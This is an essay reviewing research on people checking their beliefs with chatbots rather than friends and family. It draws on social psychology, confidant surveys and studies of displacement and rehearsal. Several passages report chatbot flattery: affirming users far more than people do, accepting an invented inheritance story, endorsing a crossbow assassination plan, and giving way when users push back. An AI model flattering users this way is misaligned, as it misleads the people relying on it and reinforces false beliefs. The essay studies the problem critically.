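# Talking ideas over with chatbots instead of friends and family

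## How people check their beliefs by talking to others

Social reality-testing means asking other people whether a belief, a plan or a reading of a situation is sound. People do it when they ask a husband whether a remark at dinner was rude, or call a friend before sending an angry letter. Many now put the same questions to chatbots, computer programs such as ChatGPT that answer in ordinary language. Researchers disagree about the effects. Some think chatbots replace a check that only other people can provide. Others think chatbots add to it, and some writers think they provide a better check than friends and family. Much of the disagreement is about three factual questions: whether people who use chatbots talk to each other less, whether a chatbot objects when an independent person would, and whether its users end up with sounder beliefs and better decisions.

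To judge the effects of talking ideas over with chatbots instead of friends and family, we need to know what those conversations with friends and family do for people. Social psychologists have studied this since the 1940s, and their results are less favorable to friends and family than one might expect.

### A quarrel at work and three people to ask

An employee quarrels with her manager on Tuesday and plans to hand in her notice on Friday. She sees the quarrel as the latest of several slights and believes the manager wants her gone. Before then, she talks to her sister, a colleague who was in the room, and an old friend who works elsewhere. Each can offer her something different.

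| | Sister | Colleague | Old friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate information | Almost none about the office | Saw the quarrel and knows how the manager treats others | Knows how other employers behave |
| Knowledge of her past | Remembers how the last job ended | A year or two | Long, with gaps |
| Willingness to object | High | Low, since they must go on working together | Fairly high |
| Stake in the result | May end up lending her the rent | Loses an ally, or inherits her work | Very little |
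| A follow-up question next month | Certain | Only if she stays | Probably, when they next speak |

Other families and offices would fill in the table differently, but few people have an adviser who does well in every row. The colleague has the best evidence but also the strongest reason to keep quiet. A stake in the result can make advice better or worse. Because the sister has one, she will think hard about the rent, but she may also prefer the safe answer. The last row is easy to overlook, but an adviser who expects to hear how things went has some reason to be careful, and an employee who expects to be asked has some reason to answer honestly.

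### Festinger's two kinds of reality

The usual starting point for thinking about such conversations is the psychologist Leon Festinger's *Informal Social Communication* (1950), which placed beliefs on a scale according to how far physical reality can settle them. At one end is a person who wonders whether a surface will break. He can hit it with a hammer, and if it breaks, someone else's assurance that it is unbreakable will do little to persuade him. At the other end is a person who looks at an election result and feels that things would be better if the loser had won. He has no physical test for this belief, and Festinger argued that it feels valid to him to the extent that people around him share it.

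The employee's questions fall at different points on the scale. She can look up her notice period in the contract and work out from her savings how long she could go without pay. The question of whether the manager was unfair to her is close to the election end.

People need agreement only from certain others to feel sure of a belief. In Festinger's example, a member of the Ku Klux Klan needs other Klansmen to agree with his views on race, but doesn't need northern liberals to. Festinger called the people whose agreement counts a reference group, and he admitted that it is hard to say in advance which group that is for a given person and opinion. This is a serious gap, because without an independent definition, any failure to sway someone can be explained by saying that whoever tried was not in the group. The gap also leaves open whether a chatbot could be part of anyone's reference group.

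Festinger mainly wanted to explain why groups become uniform. In his account, people talk to reduce differences of opinion. They direct most of this talk at the members who differ from them most, and once everyone agrees, the pressure to talk falls to zero. The idea grew out of a study of housing for married students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which *Leon Festinger*, a memoir by his former student Schachter (1994), describes. Students who saw a lot of each other held similar attitudes about the housing, and students with unusual attitudes tended to be socially isolated. These correlations could not show whether friendship produced agreement or the reverse, so Festinger's group turned to laboratory experiments. Under the resulting theory, a group can still settle on an incorrect opinion.

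In a second paper in 1954, Festinger extended the argument from opinions to abilities and named the theory of social comparison. He proposed that people have a drive to evaluate both, since misjudging either can be punishing or even fatal. They prefer an objective measure and compare themselves with others when they can't find one. A runner can use a stopwatch, though he still needs other people's times to know whether he is fast. A would-be poet depends much more on readers' opinions. Festinger added that the urge to compare weakens as the other person becomes more different from oneself. The employee will therefore compare her treatment with that of a colleague of the same rank before comparing it with the managing director's. Similar people understand the situation quickly, but they are also likely to see it from the same point of view.

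### Why agreement feels like truth

Hardin and Higgins (1996), in *Shared Reality*, went further and dropped the division between physical and social reality. They argued that any experience, even the touch of a stone, remains a dependable fact about the world only to the extent that other people verify it. Their best evidence comes from experiments that the psychologist Muzafer Sherif reported in the 1930s. Sherif sat people in a dark room, showed them a fixed point of light, which appears to wander in the dark, and asked them to judge its movement. People who did this with only the experimenter present each settled around their own figure. When they later judged in groups, their answers converged, though the figure differed from group to group. The participants denied going along with the others and insisted that they were reporting what they saw. In follow-up studies, groups kept their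 figure even after all the people who had set it had left.

The light never moved. When a later experimenter told people that any movement they saw was subjective, 60% of them stopped converging on the answers of a stooge. The other 40% did not believe the experimenter and converged as usual.

Hardin and Higgins's claim about the stone is hard to accept in its strongest form, since a castaway can learn alone which berries make him sick. But the difference between the two theories matters little for conversations like the employee's, because Festinger also expected people to rely on one another when judging whether somebody behaved unfairly.

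A more careful statement followed in 2009. Echterhoff, Higgins and Levine (2009), in *Shared Reality*, defined shared reality as the experience of having an inner state in common with someone else about something in the world. They set four conditions:

- The people must have a belief, feeling or judgement in common, and matching behaviour is not enough. A boy who copies his sister's nodding while she listens to a song is mocking her.
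- The common state must be about some target, such as a new colleague or a film.
- The right motives must lie behind it, chiefly the wish to understand the target and the wish to connect with the other person. Agreeing with the boss to get a promotion does not qualify.
- The person must actually feel that the connection has succeeded.

"Reality" in this definition means what feels real to the person, whether or not an outside observer could confirm it, so someone can have a shared reality with a person who does not agree. Echterhoff and colleagues imagine a newcomer to a laboratory who finds the established members arrogant and takes another newcomer's tense manner as a sign that she thinks so too. The second newcomer actually idolises them and is nervous, but until she says so, the first feels that they fully agree. The employee could likewise mistake her friend's sigh on the telephone for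 agreement.

The same research suggests that telling a story to someone can alter the teller's memory of it. In the standard experiment, a student reads a sketch of a man called Michael, who rarely changes his mind even when he might do better to. The sketch fits "persistent" and "stubborn" about equally well. The experimenter mentions in passing that a listener likes or dislikes Michael, and the student then describes him to that listener. Students slant the description to suit the listener. Ten minutes to several weeks later, depending on the study, the experimenter asks them to recall the original sketch as accurately as they can, and their memory of it is slanted the same way as their description.

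*Shared Reality* (Higgins, Rossignac-Milon and Echterhoff, 2021) reviews a test of whether the slanted words alone produce this effect. Some students were paid to tailor their descriptions to the listener, and others were told to exaggerate for their own amusement. Both groups slanted their descriptions more than the ordinary group did, but their memories showed no bias. Trust seems to matter as well. *Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory* (Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll, 2005) found the bias when people spoke to a member of their own group but not when they spoke to an outsider. The bias also disappeared when speakers learned that the listener had failed to work out whom they were describing.

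If the employee's sister has never liked the manager, the employee will probably emphasize the manager's worst lines when telling her the story, and may later remember the quarrel that way. If so, her next adviser will hear the revised version. A sketch of a stranger is very different from one's own quarrel, so the size of the effect here is unknown, but Echterhoff and colleagues cite further work showing that eyewitnesses' memory of an event shifted after they had retold it to suit a listener.

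Agreement also makes people surer. In *Merged Minds* (Rossignac-Milon, Bolger and colleagues, 2020), pairs of strangers met online and tried to work out what was going on in some ambiguous pictures. Those who felt that they and their partner had the same thoughts at the same time trusted the partner more as a source of truth and ended up more certain about the pictures. This held when the researchers controlled for how similar people thought their partners were and how well they felt listened to. The finding is a correlation, and it concerns certainty rather than accuracy. Prislin et al. (2012), in *Populism vs. elitism*, also distinguish knowing clearly what one thinks of something from being sure that one's view is correct. Agreement from others can make people sure they are right without making it clear to them what they think. After three sympathetic conversations, the employee may feel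 entirely justified and still be unable to say exactly what the manager did wrong.

Close partners also tend to protect their agreement rather than test it. In another experiment with the same measure, researchers used a fictitious computer analysis to tell romantic couples that they experienced sights, textures and tastes less alike than the average couple. Couples who had started with a strong sense of shared reality responded by rebuilding it, finishing each other's ideas more and bringing up more private jokes. Shared reality can also play a part in decisions. Rossignac-Milon and Echterhoff (2024) found that the link between close others' attitudes and people's own vaccination and precautions against Covid-19 depended on how strongly people felt they shared a reality with them.

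Agreement can still be useful evidence. *How wise is the crowd* uses models and simulations to show that, under a wide range of conditions, an observer who sees several people converge on an answer can reasonably infer that it is accurate. The strength of the evidence depends on whether the advisers would have answered differently had the belief been false. The sister has heard one side, from someone in tears, and would probably have said "how awful" whoever started the quarrel, so her agreement is weak evidence. The colleague saw the quarrel, so it would mean more if the colleague also thought the manager was out of line. It would be much stronger evidence if the colleague said the employee started it, because that is uncomfortable to say. But all these answers may feel alike to the person who receives them, and the warmest may feel the most convincing.

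### Bubbles and echo chambers

In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes two ways a whole circle of advisers can fail. In an epistemic bubble, people don't hear other views. The employee would be in one if she spoke only to her sister and her friend, neither of whom has met the manager. Nobody has done anything wrong, and the problem is simple to fix. If someone mentioned that the manager had spent the previous week covering for her mistakes, she would see the situation differently.

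People in an echo chamber hear other views, but they have learned in advance to distrust anyone who holds them. Suppose a group of disgruntled staff has told the employee for months that anyone who defends the manager is angling for promotion. When the colleague says that the manager had a point, she assumes the colleague wants a promotion, which confirms what the group predicted. More exposure to the other side does not help and can make matters worse, so any repair has to begin with trust. Talk inside either kind of circle may also push its members further in the direction they already leaned, which psychologists call group polarization.

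### Whom people confided in before chatbots

The best-known evidence on who gives this kind of advice comes from the General Social Survey, a long-running face-to-face survey of American adults. In 1985 its interviewers asked people to name those with whom they had discussed "matters important to you" in the past six months. Sociologists call the people named confidants. Peter Marsden published the standard description of the answers in 1987. The typical network was small, with about three people, roughly half of them relatives. The confidants also tended to know one another. This matters for anyone who wants a second opinion, because closely knit circles usually consist of similar people and offer fewer independent sources of information.

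The question is vaguer than it looks. When other researchers asked what the important matters had been, some people mentioned getting a haircut. But the question does seem to identify advisers. In a study of managers, the people they named overlapped heavily with the people they would consult about changing jobs.

McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Brashears (2006), in *Social Isolation in America*, compared these answers with those from 2004, when the survey repeated the question. The average number of confidants had fallen from 2.94 to 2.08, and the share of people who named nobody had risen from 10.0% to 24.6%. Fewer people named each of the three kinds of adviser the employee has. Between 1985 and 2004, the share who named at least one friend fell from 73.2% to 50.6%, a coworker from 29.4% to 18.0%, and a brother or sister from 21.1% to 14.1%. The share who named a husband, wife or partner rose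 from 30.2% to 38.1%, and the share whose partner was their only confidant nearly doubled, to 9.2%.

Newspapers took this finding as proof that the country had become lonelier, but Fischer (2009) argued in *The 2004 GSS Finding of Shrunken Social Networks* that it was almost certainly a fault in the data. The survey's staff had already found 41 people whom they had wrongly recorded as naming nobody, and the corrected shares were 8.1% in 1985 and 22.6% in 2004. Fischer gave further reasons to doubt the remaining increase. When the same survey asked people in 2002 how many friends and relatives they felt close enough to talk to about personal or important problems, only 5% had none, even though the question excluded coworkers and anyone at home. Of those recorded as naming nobody in 2004, 80% said elsewhere in the interview that they kept in touch with at least three friends or relatives. Even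 among members of four or more types of organisation, the share naming nobody rose from under 3% in 1987 to 14.9% in 2004. When one of the original researchers questioned 839 of the 2004 participants again two years later, their answers were closer to those from 1985 than to their own from 2004.

McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Brashears (2009), in *Models and marginals*, replied that any plausible way of modelling the data still shows a decline. Later researchers have mostly disagreed. Paik and Sanchagrin (2013), in *Social Isolation in America: An Artifact*, traced much of the reported isolation to particular interviewers, some of whom had recorded improbably large numbers of people with no one to talk to. Lee and Bearman (2017), in *Important Matters in Political Context*, noted that the 2004 interviews took place during a bitterly divided election period, when people were apt to take "important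 matters" to mean politics and to name fewer discussion partners. They concluded that the survey does not justify claims of growing isolation. The near-tripling is therefore unreliable. A modest decline remains possible, since Fischer himself reports that the share of people with nobody to turn to when feeling down rose from 2% in 1986 to 4% in 2002.

The episode is relevant to chatbots because it produced an earlier version of the same worry. McPherson and colleagues suggested that the internet and mobile phones might be replacing older ties, before anyone had established that those ties had declined. Pew Research Center's *Social Isolation in America* notes that their study did not examine this possibility.

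The sociologist Mario Small has questioned the assumption that people take important matters to those they are closest to. In a survey of 2,000 American adults that he reported in 2013, about 45% of the people named as discussion partners were not people the respondents considered important to them. Some had relevant knowledge, and others happened to be there when the subject was on the respondent's mind. In his later book *Someone to Talk To* (2017), which follows a group of graduate students, Small adds that people sometimes avoid those closest to them because those people have a stake in the matter. The employee may well tell a near-stranger at the gym before she tells her sister, who would worry and ring their mother. So a chatbot might replace conversations with near-strangers as well as those with friends and family.

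### Displacement, complement and compensation

Suppose the employee types the whole story into a chatbot at eleven on Tuesday night. The effect on her conversations with people depends on what she would have done otherwise, for which there are three main possibilities.

Suppose an employee asks a chatbot about something her manager said. If she would otherwise have rung her sister, the chatbot has displaced a human conversation, which is also called substitution. If she still rings her sister, the chatbot is a complement. The term also covers cases where human conversation increases or improves, such as when the exchange leads her to ask a colleague what the manager actually said. In compensation, she consults the chatbot because no suitable person is available, so no human conversation is lost. Her sister may be on a night shift and her friend asleep in another time zone, and she may not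 know her colleague well enough to ring at eleven at night.

The typed exchange could be identical in all three cases, so researchers cannot tell them apart using only a record of what people ask chatbots. Counting conversations with people can also mislead. The employee might settle the matter with the chatbot on Tuesday and ring her sister on Wednesday to announce that she is leaving. The sisters still talk, perhaps for as long as they would have anyway, but they never have the conversation in which the sister could have changed the employee's mind.

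## The view that chatbots displace a check only people can give

The employee's Wednesday call, in which she announces a decision that she might once have put up for discussion, illustrates the worry behind the displacement view. Several writers have contributed parts of the argument, which runs as follows:

1. Time and attention are limited, so time spent talking to a chatbot may come out of time spent talking to people.
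2. A chatbot is easier to reach than a friend, and confiding in it is less embarrassing.
3. When it agrees, the user feels that another mind agrees.
4. It has no independent access to the user's world and knows her situation only from what she types.
5. So a chatbot can satisfy the wish for confirmation while nobody tests the belief.

The claims about time, ease and feeling are empirical, so surveys or experiments could disprove them. The claim about access is partly conceptual, because it depends on what counts as independent access. The conclusion also depends on an unlisted assumption that people seek a second opinion because they feel unsure, and stop once the feeling passes. Festinger assumed much the same when he argued that the pressure to talk falls to zero once a group agrees. This assumption is also empirical, and it can't hold for every conversation, since the employee may ring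 her sister for company or about the rent, however sure she feels.

### Osler on tools and partners

The philosopher Lucy Osler has given the fullest account of how a chatbot's agreement could pass for a person's. In *Hallucinating with AI* (2025), she starts from the theory of distributed cognition, which holds that thinking can extend across a person and the things they use. The standard example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and finds his way to a museum by looking up the address in a notebook he always carries. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of his memory. Other people can play a similar role. When a long-married couple recall an event together, each supplies details and corrects the other. They also give each other the sense that the event happened as they remember it, which a notebook can't do.

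Osler thinks that people's grip on reality depends heavily on this kind of confirmation. When she hears ringing, she asks her partner whether they hear it too, because if they don't, her tinnitus may be getting worse. People look for the same sort of confirmation about what an argument with a colleague meant.

Like Otto's notebook, a chatbot stores what users have told it and helps them think. But it also replies, and many users experience it as what Osler calls a "quasi-Other", something they address as "you" even though most of them don't believe it is conscious. In the University of Exeter's *Generative AI does not just hallucinate at us*, she writes that its agreement can make false beliefs "feel shared with another, and thereby more real". Its answers also seem authoritative because they draw on a vast body of human writing.

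Osler's main case is Jaswant Singh Chail, who went to Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow in 2021 to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He believed he was a Sith assassin, a kind of villain from *Star Wars*, and his companion chatbot had told him his plan was wise. Clinicians judged that he had psychosis, so his case is a poor guide to ordinary users, and a smaller example is more useful. If Osler asks Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, how to retrieve a huge inheritance that her mother is hiding in a Swiss vault, it accepts the story and suggests talking to her mother, looking into Swiss law or hiring a lawyer.

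*Knowing oneself through and with AI* (Osler, 2025) describes what a relative can add. Osler's sister would readily agree that Osler is a bossy older sister, but might question it if Osler described herself as a quiet one. A chatbot that has only the user's account can't check it against anything else. By choosing what to disclose, users can get it to support the version of events they prefer, and then mistake their own opinion for someone else's. If the employee leaves out the deadlines she missed, the chatbot will advise her as if her manager had snapped for no reason.

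The same chapter contains some support for the assumption missing from the list. Osler borrows the philosopher Nguyen's idea that the pleasant feeling of having understood something encourages people to stop inquiring, even when they have understood very little. She applies it to fitness trackers, whose numbers look clearer than they are. A chatbot's neat summary of the quarrel might likewise encourage the employee to stop inquiring.

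### Existential drift

In *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, Nielsen and Osler (2026) suggest that having such conversations for a long time might change a person's sense of what is real and ordinary, which is more basic than any particular belief. They doubt, however, that "AI psychosis", a popular label for delusions that develop alongside heavy chatbot use, is a new disorder.

Nielsen and Osler start from phenomenology, the philosophical study of the structure of experience. On their account, the world seems objective to us partly because other people see it too, from their own positions. Other people add to our view of the world, correct it and sometimes resist it. A chatbot has no position of its own, yet its replies can feel as though they come from someone who has one. A user may therefore move gradually into a private version of the world while feeling that she still shares it with somebody.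 Nielsen and Osler call this "existential drift". They distinguish it from "epistemic drift", another group's term for a progressive loss of confidence in shared reality or accepted knowledge.

The user might feel a tension between the world she inhabits with the chatbot and the world around her, or she might not notice the drift at all. Someone whose view of things has become strange would normally feel cut off from other people, which is unpleasant but also a warning. The chatbot's apparent understanding can hide the signs. The psychologist Paul Bloom raises a related worry in *A.I. Is About to Solve Loneliness. That's a Problem* (2025). He argues that the discomfort of loneliness shapes people in ways they don't recognize, and that they may not like what they become without it.

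Cults and conspiracy groups also confirm odd views of the world, but they give their members a community. Nielsen and Osler suggest that the chatbot user, who has no such community, ends up in something like a "self-world".

They call the two forms speculative and say that for most users the chatbot's lack of a real perspective may matter little, because it is one voice among many. They worry instead about people whose ties to others are already weak. Existential drift therefore gives the displacement view only limited support. It describes how a chatbot might keep an isolated person isolated, but it doesn't explain how someone with a sister, a colleague and an old friend would stop consulting them.

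### Time and the record of earlier technologies

The concern that artificial companions could take time or attention better spent on friends and family is older than today's chatbots. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) traces it to a 2010 work by Bryson. The concern is a special case of social displacement theory. In *Social media use, social displacement, and well-being*, Hall and Liu (2022) define the theory for social media as the idea that time spent there replaces face-to-face time, particularly with close friends and family, and so reduces well-being. Hall (2020), in *Social Displacement*, traces the worry about displacement back to the telephone.

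The best-known early evidence for the theory is *Internet paradox* (1998), in which Robert Kraut and his colleagues followed 169 people in 73 Pennsylvania households during their first one to two years online. Those who used the internet more came to talk less with the family they lived with. Their social circles shrank, and they became lonelier and more depressed. The researchers called this a paradox because people were using the internet mainly to communicate.

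The same team later found that most of these effects had not lasted. In *Internet Evolution and Social Impact*, Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues followed up with 208 people from the original families two to three years after they first went online. Heavier use was no longer associated with less family conversation or smaller social circles, and the increase in stress was the only earlier harm that remained.

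The team also studied more than 400 people who had recently bought a computer or a television. Over a year, those who used the internet more had slightly larger increases in face-to-face contact with friends and family. As people gained access, the only home activity that declined overall was watching television. The researchers had planned an experiment in which they gave free internet service to half of the households with new computers. But 84% of the other half got online themselves within six months, so the researchers had to compare heavier users with lighter ones. The results are therefore correlations, although the team accounted for how sociable people had been at the start.

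These averages combined groups of people who fared differently. Kiesler and colleagues had set out two rival hypotheses: that shy or poorly supported people would gain most from the internet ("social compensation"), or that people who already had friends would ("rich get richer"). In *Internet Paradox Revisited*, Kraut, Kiesler and colleagues (2001) found a pattern that fits the second, with better outcomes for extraverts and people with more support and worse ones for introverts and people with less. If chatbots followed the same pattern, the people with the fewest advisers would be the most likely to lose out.

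Research on social media has not supported the theory either. The University of Kansas' *Study dispels notion that social media displaces human contact* (2018) describes two tests by Jeffrey Hall, Michael Kearney and Chong Xing. In the first, they looked at a nationally representative group of Americans in 2009 and 2011, when Facebook was spreading quickly, and found no consistent effect of social media on how often people went out, visited friends or talked on the telephone. In the second, they texted 116 people five times a day for five days to ask what they had been doing in the previous ten minutes. People who had used social media earlier in the day were no more likely to be alone later.

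According to the University of Kansas' *In-person socialization down, but social media isn’t to blame, researcher says* (2022), official surveys from the United States, Britain and Australia show similar declines in face-to-face contact between 1995 and 2021. But the decline began well before social media, and Hall thinks work and commuting are the main competitors for time with other people. Technology use can rise across a country while face-to-face contact falls, without anyone replacing one with the other. Hall and Liu also separate differences between people from changes within one person. Heavy users might see their friends less than light users because they are shyer. To show displacement, a study would have to find that the same person sees her friends less when she uses the technology more.

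This record should make us doubt any simple claim that a new technology reduces time with friends, but it is an imperfect guide to chatbots. Kiesler and colleagues suspect that the internet became better for people's social lives partly because more of their friends and relatives got access to it. A chatbot does not become a better way to reach the employee's sister when the sister starts using one too. These studies also measured how much contact people had, not what they asked each other, so they would have missed what changed in the sisters' Wednesday call.

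The displacement view may not need the claim about time. The employee's exchange with the chatbot might take ten minutes, leaving her the whole evening to ring her sister. If she doesn't, the more likely reason is that she considers the question settled.

### Ease and embarrassment

Chatbots are easy to reach. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) examines accounts relevant to teenagers, including one from a user who liked getting support without waiting for permission, an appointment or someone to be free. Osler cites evidence that some people prefer to tell a chatbot about things they find embarrassing.

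But convenience is compatible with all three possibilities in the employee's case. The user who would otherwise have waited describes compensation, at least for the moment when no one was free. Another chatbot user, quoted in *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), comes closer to describing displacement. This user had become more dependent on chatbots for emotional support and felt that this was getting in the way of seeking help from friends, family or professionals. Comments like these show that some people experience displacement, but they can't be used to estimate how many.

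Convenience might also gradually change what people expect of each other. Another user in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* said that the chatbot supplied most of what they wanted and that real people now found it harder to measure up. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) similarly reports that people who talked to a flattering chatbot grew less satisfied with their real-world interactions over the course of a study.

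Embarrassment can be part of the check. Before an employee tells her sister that she plans to resign with nothing else lined up, she has to imagine her sister's reaction, and she may drop the plan before she calls. She has less reason to imagine anyone's reaction when she types the plan into a chatbot. Myra Cheng, who studies flattery by chatbots, worries in an article from Stanford University (2026) that AI makes it "really easy to avoid friction with other people". But embarrassment also stops some people from asking anyone, and they may be better off asking a chatbot than keeping the question to themselves.

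### Whether the agreement feels like a person's

Osler supports this claim mainly by describing how people talk to chatbots, and she acknowledges that it depends on the use. Telling ChatGPT about one's day is more likely to feel like dealing with someone than asking it to write code. People also differ. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) found that people with a stronger desire for social connection tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and that those who saw it that way reported greater effects on their relationships with family and friends.

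The feeling of company that Osler finds dangerous might also help people get on with each other. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* cites a study of people who used Replika, a companion chatbot. The more conscious and humanlike they thought it was, the more positively they saw it, and this went along with reported benefits for their relationships with friends and family.

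The feeling is a worse guide to the truth when it comes from a chatbot, though. You can usually infer something about the strength of a friend's evidence from how certain she says she is. *Technological folie à deux* (2025), which is mainly about feedback loops between chatbots and mental illness, argues that a chatbot's confident wording may depend more on its earlier statements and the user's reactions than on accuracy. It adds that chatbots tend to change their positions too readily when users challenge them. If the employee gets the chatbot to concede that the manager was in the wrong, she may think her argument persuaded it when it only gave in because she repeated herself.

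### What a chatbot can check

The chatbot, the employee's sister and the employee's old friend have never met the manager, and all three will get only the employee's side. If that disqualified an adviser, it would disqualify many of the people anyone consults. But the sister knows the employee, and learned much of what she knows by watching her. She may remember that the employee's last job also ended with a manager who supposedly wanted her gone. Some chatbots can use information from earlier conversations, but most of what they have about the employee came from her. The employee could paste in the manager's emails, which would add evidence from someone else, but she would choose which ones.

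Many useful tests need no outside knowledge of the quarrel. A lawyer who has never met the other side can find holes in a client's story by asking questions, and a chatbot can ask what happened just before the manager raised her voice. It can also explain what a resignation letter usually commits someone to, which the sister may not know. The claim that nobody tests the belief is therefore too strong. A chatbot can check whether the employee's story is consistent and fits what is generally known, but it can't compare the story with what happened in the office. It also may not use the checks it has. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

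Osler accepts that companies could make chatbots flatter less and check more facts, but she thinks chatbots would still lack the experience of the world needed to judge when to go along with a user and when to push back. Her Swiss vault example suggests that she is partly right. A stranger on a train wouldn't know her mother either, but would probably ask how she had found out about the vault. Claude could have asked the same thing, so better design might fix its lack of scepticism in this example. The sister's raised eyebrow is harder to replace, because it depends on having known Osler for years.

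### Books, diaries and search engines

One objection to this view is that people had alternatives to friends and family before chatbots. They could look up in an etiquette book whether a remark was rude, confess anything in a diary, and search online for medical answers in the middle of the night. If people's judgement survived all of these, it may survive chatbots too.

Osler replies that none of these feels like a person agreeing. Writing in a diary can help the employee work out what she thinks, but the page doesn't reply and she knows the words are her own. A book's author has an independent mind but wrote without knowing her, so could not adjust the advice to please her. In *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) point out that search engines typically show a range of sources for the reader to compare, while a chatbot usually gives one answer and leaves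 out the alternatives.

The contrast is real but easy to exaggerate. Someone who searches for signs that her manager wants her gone will find plenty of pages to confirm it, and many self-help books are warmly encouraging. Osler herself says that cults and conspiracy groups can confirm false beliefs, and that they differ from chatbots partly because a person has to make the effort to find them. The objection most weakens the claims about time and ease, because people also spend hours with books and can read them without embarrassment. It does less to weaken the claim that a chatbot feels like another mind, since the employee can't learn from an etiquette book that she, in particular, was right.

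### What the friend loses

If the employee stops asking her sister for advice, the sister may lose something too. Ghosh and colleagues draw on feminist ethics, which treats care as a continuing practice between people that involves responsibility, reciprocity and the possibility of repair. A chatbot responds without taking on any of these obligations. On this view, the sister learns how the employee is doing by hearing about the quarrel, and can more easily bring up her own troubles next month. She also finds out whether her own ideas about managers hold up. Osler's example of a married couple suggests a further loss. If each of them remembers partly through the other, and one starts going over the past with a chatbot instead, the other has nobody to correct a faulty memory.

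This argument is partly about what giving advice consists of, so proof that the chatbot gave the employee better advice would not answer it. How much the sister loses is an empirical question. Requests for advice can be a burden, and one user in *The Rise of AI Companions* liked being able to see many options "without bothering a bunch of real-life people". A sister who has heard about the manager every week since March might be glad of a break. But Ghosh and colleagues also expect that people who get used to effortless, affirming conversation will find it harder to keep up relationships that require patience and disagreement. If they are right, the employee may have less patience with her sister's objections when she eventually calls her.

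## The view that chatbots add to human conversation or check ideas better

There are two objections to the idea that chatbots displace a check only people can give. On the complement view, the employee either still asks her sister or turns to the chatbot when she has nobody to ask. On the better-check view, her sister was never a very good check, so the employee may decide more wisely if she asks the chatbot instead. One person could believe both, but they reflect different values. If the sisters stopped discussing decisions, someone who holds the complement view would be worried, while someone who holds the better-check view might be pleased.

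### Practice before the real conversation

If the employee decides to talk to her manager about what happened on Tuesday before resigning, she could type out what she plans to say and ask the chatbot to reply as the manager might. She might then notice that her second sentence is an accusation. In *Stop Letting AI Run Your Social Life* (Haupt, 2026), the psychiatrist Nina Vasan says that people who do this are "trying to get the words right before they risk the relationship".

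Liu and Ishfaq (2026), in *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?*, asked 17 young American adults how a chatbot should help with situations such as a quarrel with a parent or telling a friend about their distress. Several already used one in this way. One man told the chatbot how the other person usually reacted to important talks, then asked for wording that would not provoke them and a way to end the conversation if it did. A woman who had used it to word disagreements with her family said she was learning the structure by heart. Another man described an argument, and when the chatbot told him he was in the wrong, he apologised. These are good examples of a chatbot helping someone return to a person with something useful to say. But the scenarios told participants that the chatbot was there to help them deal with the other person, not to take their side or comfort them in that person's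 place, so the study can't show how common this kind of use is.

Some experimental evidence suggests that practice works. In *Rehearsal*, Shaikh, Chai and colleagues (2023) built a program that lets users argue with a simulated opponent and see how other replies might have gone. They trained 40 people, some with the program and some with lecture material on the theory of conflict behind it. Each person then had an unaided argument with someone working for the researchers. Those who had practised with the program used 67% fewer competitive moves, such as threats, and twice as many cooperative ones than the others. They did no better on a written test of the theory.

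*Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment in which 968 Americans tried to comfort a chatbot playing someone with a trouble such as a lost job. Everyone had three conversations, and some people received feedback from an AI coach after each one. Among those who had the coach, 21.6% improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 2.9% of those without feedback. Both groups practised the same amount, so the gain seems to have come from the feedback. However, the researchers tested people only on conversations with chatbots, so the result is weaker evidence than the smaller study about how people talk to a relative. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* reports that autistic adults who practised with Noora, a chatbot from Stanford, did use their new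 skills in real conversations.

The employee's ordinary chatbot may be worse for practice than these programs. Shaikh and colleagues found that the language models of the time agreed with users too quickly to simulate a conflict. They made their program choose a strategy before writing each reply, and it would settle only after the user had appealed several times to both sides' interests. *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal* (2026) describes a similar problem among researchers who practised interviewing simulated people, whose conversations went so smoothly that they had fewer chances to practise the difficult parts. If the simulated manager is too agreeable, the employee may be unprepared for her real one.

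### When there is nobody suitable to ask

The other half of the complement view is that chatbots can compensate for something missing in a person's life. The fullest interviews on this are in *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026), with 15 users of ChatGPT and 15 users of the companion chatbot Replika, all of whom used their chatbot for more than three hours a week. A student who felt isolated after moving to a new city confided in ChatGPT. A manager asked it about things at work that he was embarrassed to admit he didn't know. A woman who had stopped going out because of a visible disability wrote a plan with her Replika for leaving the house, and could text it if she needed help.

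Most of the 30 people called their chatbots a supplement to human relationships, and nearly all the Replika users said they would still prefer a human relationship when circumstances allowed. One woman described the two as "more like a complement than a competition". But she said this while considering what she would do if a future partner made her choose between him and her Replika, and she admitted she didn't know.

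Two other participants contradict the view more directly. A divorced man of 43 said he stopped looking for human dates as soon as he met his Replika, because human partners come with baggage, medical problems or a pet he is allergic to. A retired social scientist of 71, who had benefited from using Replika as a diary, thought it was dangerous for a companion to offer to be someone's other half because this removes the need to negotiate. "Everything about her echoes everything from you", he said. Interviewees can report how they use a chatbot, but they can only guess what they would have done without it. These interviews are also more about company and affection than second opinions.

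It is hard to say when someone has "nobody to ask". Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used chatbots for emotional support. Asked why they had gone to a chatbot rather than a person, 62.4% said they did not want to burden or worry anyone, 53.0% said they feared judgement or misunderstanding, and 40.1% said they had nobody they trusted to talk to. So at least a fifth of the sample had someone they trusted but held back to avoid burdening or worrying them.

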